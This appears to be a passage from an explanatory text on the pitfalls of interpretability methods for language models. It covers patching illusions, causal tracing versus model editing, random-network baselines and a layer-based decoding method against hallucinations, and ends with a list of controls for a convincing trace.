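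Suppose the researcher now copies only the position along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71). The two vectors differ by about 1.41 along it, so the patch adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (1, 1), and the lake vector becomes (0, 1). The second number is now active, which changes the answer. The patch has used a difference that later layers ignore to activate a route that was dormant in both runs, but the result looks as if the block had stored the meaning of "bass".

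Makelov and colleagues found such directions in a real model, using a task that involves identifying who receives an object in a sentence. A learned direction in one MLP layer seemed to carry information about the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. They also described a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, and they argue that patches there are less prone to the illusion.

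Wu and colleagues (2024), whose method had found some of the disputed directions, rejected this interpretation. One of their arguments, as Méloux and colleagues summarise it, was that the method still lets researchers predict and control the model. That answers the objection if the aim is control, but it doesn't show that the model used the same route before anyone intervened.

A more recent control doesn't require deciding which routes are dormant. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares a learned patch with one that replaces the whole state at the same place. Replacing the whole state involves no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. If patching part of the state has a larger effect than replacing all of it, the excess needs an explanation.

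They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the answer the other way. In the example above, the diagonal direction has an effect of +1 and the perpendicular direction has an effect of −1, so the total is zero.

The excess can be large. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to change Qwen2.5-0.5B's judgement of a film review and patched it into the last hidden state. This moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual training objective keeps rewarding a larger effect. When they instead trained the direction to match the network's own effect, most of the excess disappeared.

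A learned "truth direction" that reverses many hallucinations could succeed because of the same kind of objective. Patching the whole hidden state would provide a reference for comparison. Experiments that replace whole vectors, such as those by Lepori and colleagues, aren't subject to this illusion. DST, a 2026 procedure, also avoids the illusion because it replaces words instead of parts of hidden states.

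### Finding a fact and changing it

Researchers often test a trace by editing the layer it points to. If the edit changes the model's answer, the trace seems to be confirmed. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked whether edits work better where causal tracing finds a stronger effect.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the effect of the MLP blocks near a layer, then edited that layer's weights to insert a false answer. They measured success by

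rewrite score = (P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before) / (1 − P(new answer) before)

An edit that raises the new answer from 10% to 91% scores 0.81 / 0.90, or 0.9.

At layer 6, the usual layer for these edits, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. If tracing showed where to edit, the correlation should have been clearly positive. Across the layers tested, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that editing methods normally change, yet the edits still worked.

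Part of the reason is that the edits worked at almost every layer tested. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. With so little variation within a layer, even a good measure of location would have had a low correlation with success. This lack of variation can't easily explain everything, since Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, measures and models.

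They also made the editing task more like causal tracing by adding noise to the subject and training the edit to restore the right answer. Tracing results then correlated with editing success, but choosing a fixed early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the trace to choose one.

Makelov and colleagues suggest a mechanism for this mismatch. They show that editing weights in this way is approximately equivalent to patching along one direction, so an edit can activate a dormant pathway in a block that never held the fact. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where information about the fact normally is, but a successful edit doesn't confirm it. For the same reason, correcting a hallucination at layer 20 doesn't show that the error began there.

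### Explanations of networks that know nothing

Some methods produce plausible findings even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. With the standard analyses of the time, parts of its brain seemed to respond to emotions, because researchers made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

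The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, but sets all its weights at random. Many patterns in the hidden states still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. The network had learned nothing about films or language, but even a random network turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn from labelled reviews which vectors tend to appear in positive ones.

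Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations, but not effects that are real and unrelated to what the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends checking for these by running the same analysis on a network with random weights and reporting how much larger the effect is in the trained one. Researchers can also randomise a single block to see whether the finding depends on it, or use a partly trained version to see whether the finding depends on later training.

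Both problems affect work on hallucinations, such as Akarlar's comparison of 28 layers and the probes that predict an error from the question alone.

The paper also distinguishes statistical noise from a mismatch between what researchers measure and what they claim. A larger sample reduces only the noise. More examples would make the estimate of the correlation between CAS and error more precise, but they wouldn't turn it into evidence about what caused the error.

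### Using located layers to improve answers

If these methods find something real, it should be possible to use it. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, attempted this with DESCAPE, a method that chooses each word partly by how much it depends on a located range of layers. It works as follows:

1. Take trivia questions that the model answers correctly. Set the output of the MLP blocks to zero in one window of seven layers at a time, and measure how much the right answer's log probability falls. The largest fall was in layers 12 to 18 for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and in layers 20 to 26 for Mistral 7B.
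2. For any candidate word, calculate the signal δ = log P(word) − log P(word with those blocks at zero).
3. Train a small network to estimate δ from a hidden state and the candidate word, so that the model doesn't have to run twice.
4. Adjust the score of each candidate while the model writes, and keep the five best partial answers at each step.

The signal was high for names and numbers and near zero for words such as "the". It was also more often extremely high for hallucinated words than for others. DESCAPE therefore rewards moderate values and penalises very high ones:

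adjusted score = log P(word) + 0.3 if δ is from 0.5 up to 3, or − 0.5 × (δ − 3) if δ is above 3

One of their examples is the question of which country in Northern Europe has had the best results in the PISA school tests since 2015. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Finland" has a log probability of −0.5 and a δ of 5, while "Estonia" has −1.2 and 2. The adjusted scores are −1.5 and −0.9, so the model's answer changes to "Estonia", which is correct.

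The next table compares DESCAPE with ordinary decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, and with beam search, which keeps five partial answers as DESCAPE does but doesn't use the signal. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. FActScore is the percentage of claims in a biography that a reference source supports.

| Test and method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
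|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, ordinary | 44.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 |
| TruthfulQA, beam search | 44.9 | 42.6 | 41.5 |
| TruthfulQA, DESCAPE | 48.5 | 43.4 | 42.2 |
| FActScore, ordinary | 47.1 | 47.0 | 40.7 |
| FActScore, beam search | 44.9 | 48.2 | 41.4 |
| FActScore, DESCAPE | 67.2 | 47.9 | 40.8 |
| Natural Questions (exact match), ordinary | 10.1 | 0.3 | 11.1 |
| Natural Questions (exact match), beam search | 7.7 | 0.4 | 8.0 |
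| Natural Questions (exact match), DESCAPE | 1.8 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

DESCAPE improved Llama's biographies strikingly and took only about 10% longer per word than ordinary decoding. But it hardly improved the other two models' biographies, and beam search did slightly better on those. On TruthfulQA, DESCAPE beat beam search by less than one point for those two models. Llama's score on that test rose entirely because its answers were more informative; the share of truthful answers fell from 62.9% to 62.0%.

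The drop on Natural Questions is less serious than it looks. Llama's answers grew from an average of 12 tokens to 44, and a long answer can't exactly match a short one. When Ryu and colleagues counted any answer that contained the right name as correct, DESCAPE scored 75.8% and ordinary decoding scored 75.4%.

A signal derived from located layers can therefore be useful, at least in one model, but it is less clear that the choice of layers is the reason. The estimated signal worked better than the real one in all three models, scoring 48.5 against 46.7 on TruthfulQA for Llama. If those layers' contribution explained the benefit, measuring it directly should have worked at least as well as an imperfect estimate. The small network that makes the estimate may be detecting some other sign of a risky word in the hidden state. Training it on the signal from a different window of layers, then decoding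 with its new estimates, would test whether the chosen layers matter.

### Controls for a convincing trace

A trace of the bass error would be much more convincing if it passed the following tests:

- The same analysis gives a clearly weaker result on a network with random weights, and a different result on similar prompts that the model answers correctly.
- The explanation predicts the effect of changes that nobody used to build it. If the trace blames a weak link between "concert" and "bass", strengthening that link should correct the answer, and it should also correct similar errors about trunks and pitchers.
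- Changes of the same size in other layers, positions or directions have less effect. If the researchers searched for the best layer, they confirm it on new prompts.
- A learned patch has no larger effect than copying the whole state from the same place, or the researchers can explain the excess.
- The predictions are better than those of someone who has only the prompt and the answer. This separates what the trace found inside the network from what any reader could have guessed.
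- At least one experiment distinguishes the explanation from a serious rival. For the bass prompt, asking "Is it an instrument?" is an easy start, because a model that says "Yes" to everything will say "Yes" again.
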